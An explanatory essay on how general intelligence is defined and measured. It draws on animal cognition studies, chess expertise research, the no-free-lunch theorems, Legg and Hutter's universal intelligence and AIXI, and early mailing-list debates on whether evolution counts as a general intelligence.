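In a meta-analysis, *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) pooled results from earlier studies and looked directly at the correlations between tasks. The average of more than 500 correlations was a little under 0.2, so performance on one task accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in another. They considered this fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals. They also recommended statistical models that can include data on how the animals are related, because these can reveal genetic links between abilities that factor analysis hides.

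Burkart and colleagues read the evidence more favourably, concluding that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence. They added that researchers still had to show that the statistical factor, g, corresponds to reasoning and flexible behaviour. Researchers were increasingly doing this for rodents, but few had tried with primates or birds. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, objected that g is a statistical abstraction and that nobody can infer from it how a mind works or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) raised a similar objection in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

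The critics are right that a general factor in test scores doesn't prove that animals have a general ability. A healthy, calm mouse may do better in every maze than a sick or frightened one, which would produce a general factor even if every mouse had a completely modular mind. Researchers can partly address this by checking the factor against other behaviour. For example, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* compares a common factor in dogs with how much they explore and how strongly new things attract them.

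### Comparing children with apes

Researchers have to compare species to explain why humans learn so many more things than chimpanzees do. Even a perfect measure of g within each species would not explain this. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward or comparing quantities. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or understanding where someone was pointing.

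| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | About 68% | About 74% |
| Chimpanzees | About 68% | About a third |
| Orangutans | About 59% | About a third |

The children were ahead only on the social tasks. If humans simply had more of a single general ability, the children should have been ahead on the other kind too. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills let children acquire their other abilities from the people around them. If so, the generality of human intelligence depends largely on a specialised ability for social learning.

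The comparison has weaknesses. Many of the apes were much older than the children, so equal scores at the time of testing don't imply equal ability to learn. Humans also ran all the tests, so the apes had to interpret the gestures of another species. A later study by Herrmann and colleagues, described in *A Modular Mind*, found that a single factor could not account for the differences between individual chimpanzees. This fits the idea of partly separate abilities, but it concerns differences within a species and can't explain the gap between chimpanzees and people.

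### Expertise, transfer and savants

Adults become specialists by using their general ability to learn. The psychologist William Chase and Herbert Simon, who had helped to create GPS, studied how this works in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. For positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others.

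Three people are a tiny sample, but many later experiments also found that masters have a large advantage in remembering real positions. Some found a small advantage for random positions too, probably because even these contain a few familiar patterns. Chase and Simon proposed that masters recognise groups of pieces they have met before and remember each group as a single item. Masters therefore remember chess positions well because of what they have learned about chess, not because they have better memories in general.

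Cosmides and Tooby compared the inherited mechanisms they proposed to experts, who solve problems quickly because they already know a lot about the domain. Learning can produce the same kind of advantage, as it does in chess masters. Burkart and colleagues use the term "secondary modules" for skills that a person learns and then practises until they become automatic. DENDRAL's Planning Rule Generator similarly used a general theory to produce fast rules for amines.

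Practising one skill seems to do little for unrelated skills. Psychologists call a benefit that carries over to an unrelated skill far transfer. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined the results of 87 publications on working-memory training and found that people improved mainly on tasks like the ones they had practised. They found no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the comparison group had also been trained. Burkart and colleagues, however, thought that some forms of working-memory training could raise general intelligence. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, pooled earlier meta-analyses of several kinds of training, including music and video games. Far transfer fell to about zero once they allowed for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive results.

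Schooling seems to have a wider effect. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) estimates that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. School takes thousands of hours and covers many subjects, so it might raise scores by adding many separate skills, or it might improve something more general. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

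The gap between power and breadth is widest in savants, people who combine a disability with one exceptional skill. *The Savant Syndrome* (Treffert, 2009) lists the usual skills as music, art, mathematics, mechanical or spatial skills, and calendar calculation. A calendar calculator can name the day of the week for a distant date within seconds, but may need help with everyday life. A human brain can therefore be very powerful in one domain without being broadly able. This doesn't mean that losing breadth creates power, because most people with similar disabilities have no such skill, and many savants practise theirs intensely.

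For most people, developing deep skill takes a great deal of time. In *Skill in Chess* (1973), Simon and Chase estimated that a master had spent between 10,000 and 50,000 hours looking at chess positions. A forty-year career at 2,000 hours a year contains 80,000 hours, enough to master eight such skills at the lower estimate but only one at the higher. However, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined studies of practice and found that it accounted for about 26 per cent of the differences in performance at games such as chess. Talent, starting age and errors in measuring practice could all contribute to the rest.

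Humans show that considerable breadth and power can coexist in a finite system. One brain can learn a language, drive a car, run a household and play chess at master level. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls humans specialised. This is true of each adult's deepest skills, but time is the main limit on how many a person can develop. A chess master could have spent the same years becoming a surgeon or a violinist, using much the same brain.

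## What the no-free-lunch theorems and universal intelligence show

People can learn both chess and surgery because each contains patterns, and a learner who finds them can avoid most wrong moves. The no-free-lunch theorems describe a world without patterns, where every search method does equally well on average. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence instead gives simple patterns a higher probability than complicated ones. With that weighting, some agents do far better than others across all computable environments.

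### Every search ties over all problems

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, compared search algorithms over every possible problem of a given size. A problem in their sense is a set of points with a value at each. For example, the points could be designs for a bridge and the values their costs. An algorithm looks up one point at a time, and can use the values it has seen to choose the next point. The basic theorem assumes that:

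- the numbers of points and possible values are finite;
- only look-ups of new points count, so an algorithm gains and loses nothing by repeating itself;
- success depends only on the values found, and not on the computing time spent choosing where to look;
- every possible assignment of values to points has equal weight.

Under these conditions, all algorithms have the same average performance after any number of look-ups. In symbols, the sum

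Σ P(d | f, m, a), taken over all problems f,

is the same for every algorithm a, where d is a sequence of values and m is the number of look-ups. Hill climbing, which keeps moving to the highest neighbouring point, therefore finds a high value no sooner on average than hill descending, which keeps moving to the lowest. Random search does as well as either.

A row of three boxes is enough to show why. Each box contains a 0 or a 1, and the searcher wants a 1. There are eight possible rows: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. Whichever box the searcher opens first, it contains a 1 in four of the eight. In the other four rows, the remaining two boxes take every combination of values, so the second box opened contains a 1 in two of them. Of the last two rows, one has a 1 in the third box opened and the other has no 1. These counts are the same whatever order the searcher opens the boxes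 in. A clever rule for choosing the second box doesn't help, because a 0 in one box carries no information about the others.

Every search solves six of the eight problems if solving one means finding a 1 within two look-ups, and four if it means finding a 1 on the first. So when all problems have equal weight, every search has the same breadth at every standard of success. To call one search broader than another, we have to leave out some problems or give them less weight.

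### Structure breaks the tie

If the values never fall from left to right, only four of the eight rows remain, and it now matters where the searcher starts.

| Problems | Finds a 1 at once, starting at the right | Finds a 1 at once, starting at the left |
|---|---|---|
| All eight rows | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Values never fall: 000, 001, 011, 111 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| The other four: 010, 100, 101, 110 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

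A searcher that starts at the right gains on the rising rows exactly what it loses on the others. But in a world that contains only rising rows, it has no such loss.

Wolpert and Macready stress that structure helps only if the choice of algorithm reflects it. Suppose the searcher knows that the values either never rise or never fall along the row, but not which. There are six such rows, and each end contains a 1 in three of them, so neither end is a better place to start. But if the first end opened contains a 0, the knowledge helps with the next choice, because the other end contains a 1 in two of the three remaining rows and the middle box in only one.

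Not every restriction gives an advantage. If exactly one box contains a 1, there are three possible rows, and every search finds the 1 on its first try in one row, its second in another and its third in the remaining one. The searches still tie because the set includes every rearrangement of the same values.

A searcher might learn the direction from experience. If the last hundred rows all rose to the right, it could start the next one at the right. This works only if the direction persists, and Wolpert and Macready found that searchers tie again when their results are averaged over all possible kinds of structure. A general learner therefore needs an assumption about its world too. But the assumption can be as broad as "patterns seen so far tend to continue", which is useful in chess, chemistry and carpentry.

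Giving every problem equal weight also gives nearly all the weight to noise. A row of 100 boxes has 2¹⁰⁰ possible contents. There are fewer than 2⁸¹ programs of 80 bits or less, so fewer than one row in 500,000 has a pattern that would shorten its description by a fifth or more.

Some people have taken the theorem to rule out general intelligence, and Yann LeCun and his co-authors have drawn on it more recently. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety, replies that it doesn't matter if an AI is bad at predicting random sequences. No system could do well in every possible universe, but a general AI has to do well only in ours, which is highly structured. This is a good reply to the claim of impossibility, but it doesn't settle how broad a finite system can be in our universe. The theorem doesn't settle that either, because it counts look-ups and leaves out computing time.

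### Legg and Hutter's measure

Whereas the theorem weights all problems equally, *Universal Intelligence* gives simple environments more weight. Its measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

The terms are:

- **π**, the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ**, an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A maze and a game of chess are both environments.
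- **E**, the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)**, the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)**, the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))**, the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description.

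The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. If simple environments have most of the weight, an agent that expects 10 will do better on average than one that expects 58.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so giving each the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter therefore answered the no-free-lunch objection by pointing out that the theorem requires a uniform distribution, which their measure doesn't use. They allowed that some other theorem might limit computable agents, but knew of none.

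*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects using Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. The weights are indeed an assumption about the world, like the assumption that values rise to the right. The success of simple theories in science is some evidence for favoring simplicity, but much weaker evidence that the weight should halve with every bit.

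### One number for breadth and power

Legg and Hutter compared the chess computer Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation. The learner takes the action that looks best 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight in the measure of universal intelligence, and Deep Blue fails almost everywhere else. The basic learner has the higher universal intelligence because it learns simple regularities in a great many environments.

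That ranking makes sense for a measure of general intelligence, but the single number combines breadth and power, so a weak generalist can tie with a strong specialist, as with a plain average. The unequal weights add a further problem, because two specialists with equal breadth and power can have very different scores. Suppose there are only four environments, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A specialist that earns the full reward in one and nothing in the others scores 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on the environment.

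The weights also depend on how simple an environment is to describe, which is different from how hard it is to do well there. Factoring a huge number is simple to describe but hard to do, while an elaborate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. The measure therefore gives no extra weight to a problem for being hard.

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence sets no limit on computation. They thought that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence was either unnecessary or wrong. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They accepted that an impossibly large table of prepared answers would count as intelligent if it did well in enough environments. The measure does account for how efficiently an agent uses data,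 since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards. But it doesn't measure how much an agent achieves with a set amount of computation, which is a large part of what power means for any real system.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises this measure is AIXI, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, described as a theory of the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. At each step, AIXI would:

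1. consider every computable environment, and rule out those that conflict with what it has seen so far;
2. weight the rest by simplicity, and by how well they predicted what it has seen;
3. work out the expected future reward of every possible plan, allowing for every response the environment might give;
4. take the first action of the best plan, observe the result and start again.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no algorithm can compute K for every environment. Finding the shortest program that produces a given result requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those would still be running after a year, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. This problem also applies to the intelligence measure itself. Legg and Veness (2011) noted in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only in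 the limit, so a practical test has to approximate it.

Even AIXI doesn't succeed everywhere. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which the first action determines all future reward. In one, action 0 leads to full reward forever and action 1 leads to none. In the other, the results are reversed. An agent can't tell the two environments apart before it acts, so no agent can be sure of succeeding in whichever one it faces. An agent designed for the right environment would succeed at once. Its advantage over AIXI comes from prior knowledge, since AIXI already has unlimited computation.

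### The cost of a bounded version

Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, in which l limits the length of the programs it considers and t limits the time each may run per step. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will receive. Before the first step, AIXItl searches through all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the programs whose estimates it can prove valid. At each step it runs all of these programs and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate.

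Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the same limits whose reward estimates can be justified in this way, where "good" refers to the estimated reward. Its running time per step is of order t × 2ˡ. Suppose the length limit l is 80 bits, the length of ten typed characters, and each program takes a millionth of a second. Choosing a single action by running 2⁸⁰ programs one after another would take about 38 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. The search for proofs beforehand takes time that grows as 2 to the power of the proof length, which is normally longer still because proofs are usually much longer than the programs they describe.

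AIXItl therefore combines great breadth with the power of the best short specialists, but it needs vastly more computation than any one of them, and could hardly start with only a specialist's total computation. It uses a very crude method that tries everything, so its requirements don't establish the minimum computation needed for generality. Hutter suggested that better ways of choosing programs and finding proofs might help, though he expected that removing the factor 2ˡ without losing universality would be very difficult.

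### How much depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. One language might have a one-word command for chess, while another needs several pages of rules. A translator between the two languages has a fixed length, so changing the reference machine changes K by no more than a constant. But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

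Legg and Hutter knew that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the effect can be almost total if the machine is unrestricted. In one construction, they take the first action of a given AIXI and define an environment in which that action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. They then choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. That AIXI therefore scores at most 0.001, while every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999.

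Another construction changes the machine that AIXI uses for its own beliefs. Leike and Hutter gave a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed rule, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent breaks it. AIXI then obeys the rule as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. It never finds out that breaking the rule wouldn't end its rewards, because trying it looks too dangerous. As a result, an AIXI built around one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Conversely, any computable rule of behaviour, including "do nothing", scores close to the maximum on some machine.

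Leike and Hutter call the machines in these proofs unnatural, and nobody would choose one to test a real agent. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. We could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Universal intelligence therefore depends on a choice of weights, just as the best place to start in a row of boxes depends on which rows occur. Mathematics alone can't determine the weights, though studying the world can narrow the choice.

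### A secret that no general reasoner can guess

We can easily construct a task at which a tiny program beats every general reasoner. A hash function turns any string into another of fixed length. It is quick to compute, but if the function is secure, nobody can work backwards from the result much faster than by guessing. Suppose someone chooses a random 256-bit string and publishes only its 256-bit hash. The task is to produce a string with that hash. A program that stores the original string can solve the task by printing it.

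The small program has the string in memory, so it succeeds at once. Anyone working from the hash alone would need about 10⁷⁷ guesses, which would take more than 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion guesses a second. A clever opponent might read the program's memory or trick its owner into revealing the string, but neither solves the problem that way.

Hutter discusses a similar case, a message encrypted with a product of two large prime numbers. AIXI would need very little data to decrypt it, because a short program can find the primes and use them to recover the message. Finding the primes takes an impractical amount of time, but AIXI has unlimited computation, so it could decrypt the message and could also find a string with the right hash. No reasoner that fits inside the physical universe could do either by brute force.

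The hash task shows that perfect generality is impossible, since no real system can match or beat every other system at every task, but it doesn't show that every system is a specialist. People can't reverse a secure hash, but they have worked out how to send probes to other planets, and chimpanzees can do neither. A system has sufficient generality if it can learn to do well across the domains its world presents, with the resources it has. This kind of generality is a matter of degree, and being unable to guess a random string hardly affects it.

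The example also provides little evidence that breadth reduces power. The small program wins because it has information the general reasoner lacks, not because it is narrow. If given the string, the general reasoner could store it in 32 bytes, answer just as quickly and keep all its other abilities. No finite memory could hold the answers to every task of this kind, since people can keep inventing new secrets, but a mind doesn't need those answers to learn chemistry or carpentry.

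## Whether evolution counts as a general intelligence

Natural selection has adapted organisms to deserts, deep oceans and the insides of other organisms, without any built-in knowledge of those places. It has also taken billions of years, and nearly all the variants it produced have died out. Whether we should call it a general intelligence depends mainly on whether its slowness and high failure rate count against its generality.

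Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether evolution counts as a general intelligence in April 2002 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and other future technologies. Goertzel said evolution had a wasteful kind of general intelligence, while Yudkowsky called it merely generic. They had been discussing a draft of Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a chapter for a book Goertzel was co-editing. The chapter describes intelligence as a complicated system of interdependent parts, and criticises AI researchers for seeking a single principle behind it.

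Goertzel was more sympathetic to single principles. His *Structure of Intelligence* (1993) had proposed that nearly all the computational problems in a mind are optimisation problems, and that minds mostly solve them by one general method. If so, a search method that can optimise anything already provides much of what a mind needs.

### Two definitions of a pattern

Yudkowsky traced the disagreement to the word "pattern". In *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, Goertzel (2002) defined a pattern as "a representation as something simpler". A process is a pattern in a thing if it is simpler than the thing and produces it at least approximately. For example, a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 contain a very strong pattern, because one line of code can print them.

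Yudkowsky replaced simplicity with ease of computation. On his definition, a process is a pattern in a thing if it usefully approximates that thing and takes less computation. He called this property tractability. He required the approximation to be useful rather than similar because similarity can mislead. Two programs may calculate the same series of numbers in completely different ways, while a copy of one of them with a single instruction deleted looks almost identical but doesn't work.

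The definitions often agree, but not always. A program that plays chess by following every possible continuation to the end of the game would fit on a page and never make a mistake. This extremely simple representation of perfect chess is a strong pattern when judged by simplicity, but it is useless when judged by the computation it requires, because it would not finish choosing its first move in the lifetime of the universe. A printed table of logarithms does worse on simplicity and better on computation, since it is much longer than the formula that generates it but saved engineers a great deal of calculation.

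Yudkowsky then extended both definitions to general intelligence. Knowledge or a procedure contributes to general intelligence if having it makes a very broad range of other things simpler (on Goertzel's definition) or reduces the computation they require (on his own). Evolution is easy to describe: copy the candidates with small changes, keep the ones that do best, and repeat. Someone who looks for simplicity will therefore see a short procedure that applies to everything, while someone who looks for reduced computation will see that most hard problems still require about as much as before. Yudkowsky thought this was why evolution seemed general to Goertzel and only generic to him.

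Goertzel replied that his definition allowed several kinds of simplicity, including a short running time. In *Re: definitions of pattern* (Yudkowsky, 2002), Yudkowsky answered that he had not found this in what he was reading. But Goertzel's *The Evolving Mind* (1993) already had a separate term for how hard it is to apply a process, so his framework could account for that difficulty. Each eventually claimed that the other's definition was a special case of his own.

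They also agreed on most of the facts. Goertzel wrote in March 2002 that genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by mutation and recombination, took days to solve moderately complex problems. He thought millennia might be an optimistic estimate of the time it would need to drive a real system toward complex goals. They still disagreed about whether to set a limit on resources before counting the problems a method can solve.

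The dispute was therefore partly about terminology, as Goertzel had suspected. In *RE: DGI Paper*, Goertzel (2002) complained that Yudkowsky used ordinary terms in unusual ways. He recalled that he and Pei Wang had once spent a long time working out a common language, after which about three quarters of their differences disappeared.

The resource limit still matters in practice because which problems are tractable depends on the resources available. Yudkowsky classed neural networks with evolution as generic, because people could train them on any problem where small improvements led towards a solution and there was enough computing power. Networks trained with far more computation now translate, write software and prove theorems, so they do reduce the resources needed to solve a wide range of problems. In *Re: DGI Paper*, Yudkowsky (2002) also doubted that a young AI could learn from the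 internet, comparing this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary. Goertzel expected an AI to start with financial and biological databases and move on to related text. Language models have since learned mostly from text, using very large amounts of computation. Yudkowsky's test for generality was reasonable, but he underestimated how many problems would pass it with more computation.

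### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Yudkowsky illustrated his definition by comparing Kasparov, at 1.8 moves a second, with Deep Blue, at 2 billion. IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's history of the machine, gives 200 million positions a second, which reduces the machine's advantage from about 1.1 billion to one to about 110 million to one. That is still more than enough for his argument. In three minutes, a typical time for a tournament move, Kasparov could examine about 320 positions and Deep Blue 36 billion, which would take Kasparov more than 600 years.

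His judgement that the two were about equally skilled is fair, since Kasparov won the 1996 match 4–2 and lost the 1997 rematch 3½–2½.

Deep Blue's pattern is stronger if strength means simplicity, since its procedure is much easier to describe than whatever happens in Kasparov's head, but Kasparov's is far stronger if we measure strength by how much search a pattern saves. Yudkowsky said Deep Blue played actual chess, by searching real positions, while Kasparov played "the Game of Regularities in Chess". This fits Chase and Simon's finding that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces.

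The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Deep Blue also used regularities, because IBM hired grandmasters to advise the team and improved the function that evaluated positions. Second, Yudkowsky's definition concerns the amount of computing, not the number of positions examined. His 2002 chapter describes a brain with a hundred trillion synapses and neurons running at 200 cycles a second, which would allow up to 20 quadrillion signals a second. IBM credits Deep Blue with 11.38 billion arithmetic operations a second, though this omits the work of its special chess chips. Signals and arithmetic operations aren't equivalent, and only part of a brain works on chess. Still, we can't conclude from these figures that Kasparov did less computing. He examined far fewer positions but may have done vastly more computing on each one.

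Evolution is at the opposite extreme from Kasparov. It tests actual organisms, one lifetime at a time. It can't look ahead, which even Deep Blue could do, or rule out a bad design based on its similarity to an earlier failure.

### Jack of all trades

In November 2002, Goertzel argued on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence that the general problem of intelligence cannot be solved without infinite computing resources. Hutter's AIXI shows what a solution would look like, but a finite system will always achieve some complex goals better than others.

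James Rogers, another participant, called this the "jack of all trades, ace of none" problem. He thought a well-designed general system could avoid much of it by becoming highly tuned to the problems it meets regularly, as people do. Goertzel agreed, but said adaptation could not remove the underlying limit. Any finite system can solve zero per cent of the problems mathematicians could formulate. It can solve only a very small percentage even of the problems within our universe, unless its information capacity is close to the universe's. He summed this up by saying that nobody can solve a twenty-pound problem with a ten-pound program, adapting a remark about proofs by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

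Goertzel was right about the limit, but the percentage is a poor measure of breadth. The powers of ten make up zero per cent of the whole numbers, yet there are infinitely many. A thermostat and a human both solve zero per cent of all possible problems, so the percentage can't distinguish them. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the percentage also gives useful problems no more weight than random ones.

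Rogers's reply is more useful for comparing real systems. If a general learner meets only a few kinds of problem, it can use its limited memory to become good at those. This leaves less memory for other kinds, but the learner can still learn them if its circumstances change. A species can adapt in a similar way, but over many generations rather than one lifetime.

### Definitions that include the cost

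Yudkowsky's position on evolution follows from his 2008 definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, which takes into account the resources an optimiser uses. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* points out that without the word "efficient", even random search would count as a universal optimiser.

The measure of optimisation power that Yudkowsky proposed the same year doesn't include this requirement. If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes would match a result, that result counts as 10 bits, whether it took a second or a million years.

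A large number of bits isn't enough for intelligence either. A magic wand that turned whatever it touched into gold would produce a very improbable outcome in every environment, but always the same one. Goertzel's definition avoids this problem by requiring a variety of complex goals. Evolution falls somewhere between the wand and a person. It has a single criterion, reproduction, but meeting it in a desert takes a very different body than meeting it in an ocean.

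Goertzel (2009) also moved towards definitions that account for the real world and the computation an agent uses. *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* measures the simplicity of goals and environments by how easily embodied agents could communicate them to one another. It also defines "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", which roughly takes an agent's success at each goal in each environment, weights it by how likely the environment is and how much the goal matters there, divides it by the computation used, and adds up the results.

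Dividing average success by computation has the problem that Robin Hanson raised about Yudkowsky's ratio. A tiny program that achieves an average success of 0.01 with one unit of computation would score 0.01, while a much better one that achieves 0.9 with 1,000 units would score 0.0009. The nearly useless program would score about eleven times higher. Comparing what programs achieve with the same amount of computation is safer. On that test, evolution does badly with little computation and may do very well with an enormous amount.

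### How slowly selection works

We can estimate evolution's speed for the simplest case, one useful gene that spreads through a population. If N is the size of the population and s is the gene's advantage, the time until nearly every member carries it is approximately

2 ln(N) ÷ s generations.

For a population of 100,000 and a gene whose carriers leave 3 per cent more offspring, this gives 2 × 11.51 ÷ 0.03, or about 768 generations. At 25 years a generation, that is about 19,000 years.

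The formula follows from compound growth. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers rises by about 3 per cent each generation. It starts near 1 to 100,000 and has to reach about 100,000 to 1, a ten-billion-fold increase that takes about 768 generations. The calculation assumes that the gene survives its first few generations, when the few carriers can easily die by accident. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of surviving this period, so the mutation would have to occur about 17 times on average before it spread.

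A breeder who already knew that the gene was useful could spread it much faster by breeding only from its carriers. If each carrier left two carriers in the next generation, one plant would have more than 100,000 descendants carrying the gene after 17 generations. Natural selection needs about 45 times as long in this example because the only information available to it is a small difference in the number of offspring.

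*Rationality, intelligence, evolution* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes evolution as an imperfect approximation of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In each generation, a gene's share of the population is multiplied by its carriers' success relative to the average, just as the probability of a hypothesis is multiplied by how well it predicted the evidence relative to the average for all the hypotheses. If 10 per cent of a population carries a gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage, the gene's share rises to about 10.27 per cent in one generation.

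In the same message he reserved "intelligence" for systems that achieve things by using an internal model of reality. This seems to exclude evolution, unless the genes in a population count as a model of past environments. But this requirement is about how a system works and has little to do with how general or powerful it is. A process without a model could in principle solve more problems, using fewer resources, than one with a model.

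The figure of 768 generations can also make evolution look slower than it is, because a population can spread many useful genes at once, especially if it reproduces sexually. However, these genes all depend on the same limited differences in births and deaths. Selection is slowest when one gene is useful only in the presence of another. If each of five genes had to become nearly universal before the next had any advantage, all five would take about 3,840 generations, plus the wait for each mutation.

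### What small steps can't reach

More time will not always help evolution. Yudkowsky points out in a 2002 chapter that evolution has no foresight, so it doesn't build complicated structures unless the parts bring an immediate advantage. A human designer can make a coordinated improvement by changing several parts at once.

In posts on SL4, Yudkowsky measured this difference by defining the distance between two designs as the computation needed to get from one to the other. The distances of two steps add up if the halfway point is useful in itself, and multiply if it isn't. Suppose a design needs ten changes, and each takes about 1,024 attempts to find. If every change is an improvement, finding them all takes about 10,240 attempts. If the changes are useless until all ten are present, it takes 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰. The finished design represents 100 bits of optimisation in both cases,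 but evolution could reach it only in the first.

An example in his chapter shows why the parts of an organ have to spread one after another. If an eye needed five genes, and one fifth of the population carried each gene independently of the others, only one animal in 3,125 would have a complete eye. A gene for a better lens is of little use to an animal that probably has no retina, so the retina has to be common before selection can favour the lens.

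But these gaps are often narrower than they seem. A part can evolve for one purpose and later serve another. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before any of them flew. A mutation that makes no difference can also spread by chance and become useful later. And evolution can make later changes easier. Yudkowsky (2002) observed in *Re: improvement via evolution* that more complex organisms offer more "handles" for adaptation, because a mutation in a single controlling gene can alter a whole coordinated system. For example, one mutation may lengthen a leg together with its muscles and blood vessels, so they don't each need a separate mutation.

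Evolution also adapts organisms only to whatever affects their reproduction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in *Re: Genius dogs* about using a superfast computer to evolve intelligent neural networks. If the computer selected networks by their answers to a particular IQ test, it would produce networks that could answer those questions but not solve other problems. The same method could produce networks for any test, but each network might be useless for anything except the test it was selected on.

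Whether evolution is general is a clearer question when the process is kept separate from its products, as with a learning algorithm and the program it trains. Natural selection itself has never solved an equation, though it produced people, who can do mathematics and build spacecraft. Yudkowsky accepted that all known successes of this kind have evolution somewhere in their causal history. But if evolution gets credit for everything its products do, it also gets credit for Deep Blue's chess, and comparing evolution with engineers no longer means anything.

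On this accounting, evolution is broad across the problems of staying alive and reproducing, where useful small steps are common. It is much less broad across all the domains in which people succeed, and more time would not make it a universal problem solver. It can still serve as an example of a process that is broader than an expert system but weaker relative to the resources it uses.

### When the specialist wins

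Evolution has produced many specialised minds and at least one fairly general one. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considered which kind takes less effort to build. In his toy model, the same effort can develop any of three sets of skills, and the specialist's set has the largest product.

Armstrong multiplied the skills because an argument by Wei Dai, another contributor to the discussion, implied that a mind with a serious weakness would lose to a more general one. Other ways to combine the numbers give different results.

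| Skills | Product | Sum | Weakest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 | 30 | 10 |
| (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 | 45 | 5 |
| (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 | 110 | 5 |

Adding up the skills would suit a mind that can choose its problems, and it favours the specialist even more. The generalist wins if we score by the weakest skill, which would suit a mind whose enemies can always attack its weak point.

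The assumption about effort matters just as much. With multiplication, the generalist would overtake the specialist if the same effort produced slightly more than 13.6 in each skill instead of 10. This could happen if the skills shared some of the effort of learning. Armstrong suggested that it might not happen, because social skill might be fairly easy to build but depend on a delicate balance that adding spatial skill would upset.

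He also had to assume that specialists don't combine well. In his example, combining minds with skills of (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) in one brain gives only (21, 21, 5). The product is 2,205, less than the 2,500 each had alone. If both kept their best skill at full strength, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a product of 50,000. Ignoring the extra effort, combining them is worthwhile as long as both main skills stay above about 22. So the model counts against general intelligence only if combining specialists destroys nearly four fifths of each one's main ability.

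Combining skills can be difficult. In the comments on the essay, one reader pointed out that there is already an optimal method for combining expert predictions. Armstrong answered that the difficulty lies in combining systems from different areas, such as one that handles people and one that predicts the stock market. Another comment gave the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. The planner has to divide time between courting royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. These decisions affect one another, so three separate experts could each give good advice without producing a good plan.

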